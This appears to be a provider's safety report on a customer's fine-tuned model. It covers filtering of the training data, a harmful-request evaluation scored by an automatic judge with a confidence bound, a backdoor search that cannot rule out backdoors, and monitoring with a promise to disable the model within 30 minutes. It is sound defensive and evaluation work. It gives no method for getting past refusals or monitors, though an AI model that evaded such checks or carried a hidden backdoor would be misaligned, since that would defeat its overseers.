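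> We trained this model on the file you submitted on 3 November, using our own code and random numbers. A signed record identifies the file, the base model and the finished weights. Before training, we ran version 12 of our content filter on every example. After training, we sent the model 3,000 harmful requests in English, with reasoning off and without your system prompt. Our automatic judge found 12 harmful answers, compared with 9 from the base model. Because the judge detected about 90% of harmful answers in our tests, we adjusted for those it misses, and we are 95% confident that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.8% of requests of this kind. This result does not cover other languages, other settings or conversations designed to get around the model's refusals. We looked for backdoors and found none, but our tests cannot rule them out. We monitor use of the model, and if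 we confirm that it is causing serious harm, we will disable it within 30 minutes. We recommend testing it for your own purpose before relying on it. These results no longer apply if you change the model or combine it with another modification.
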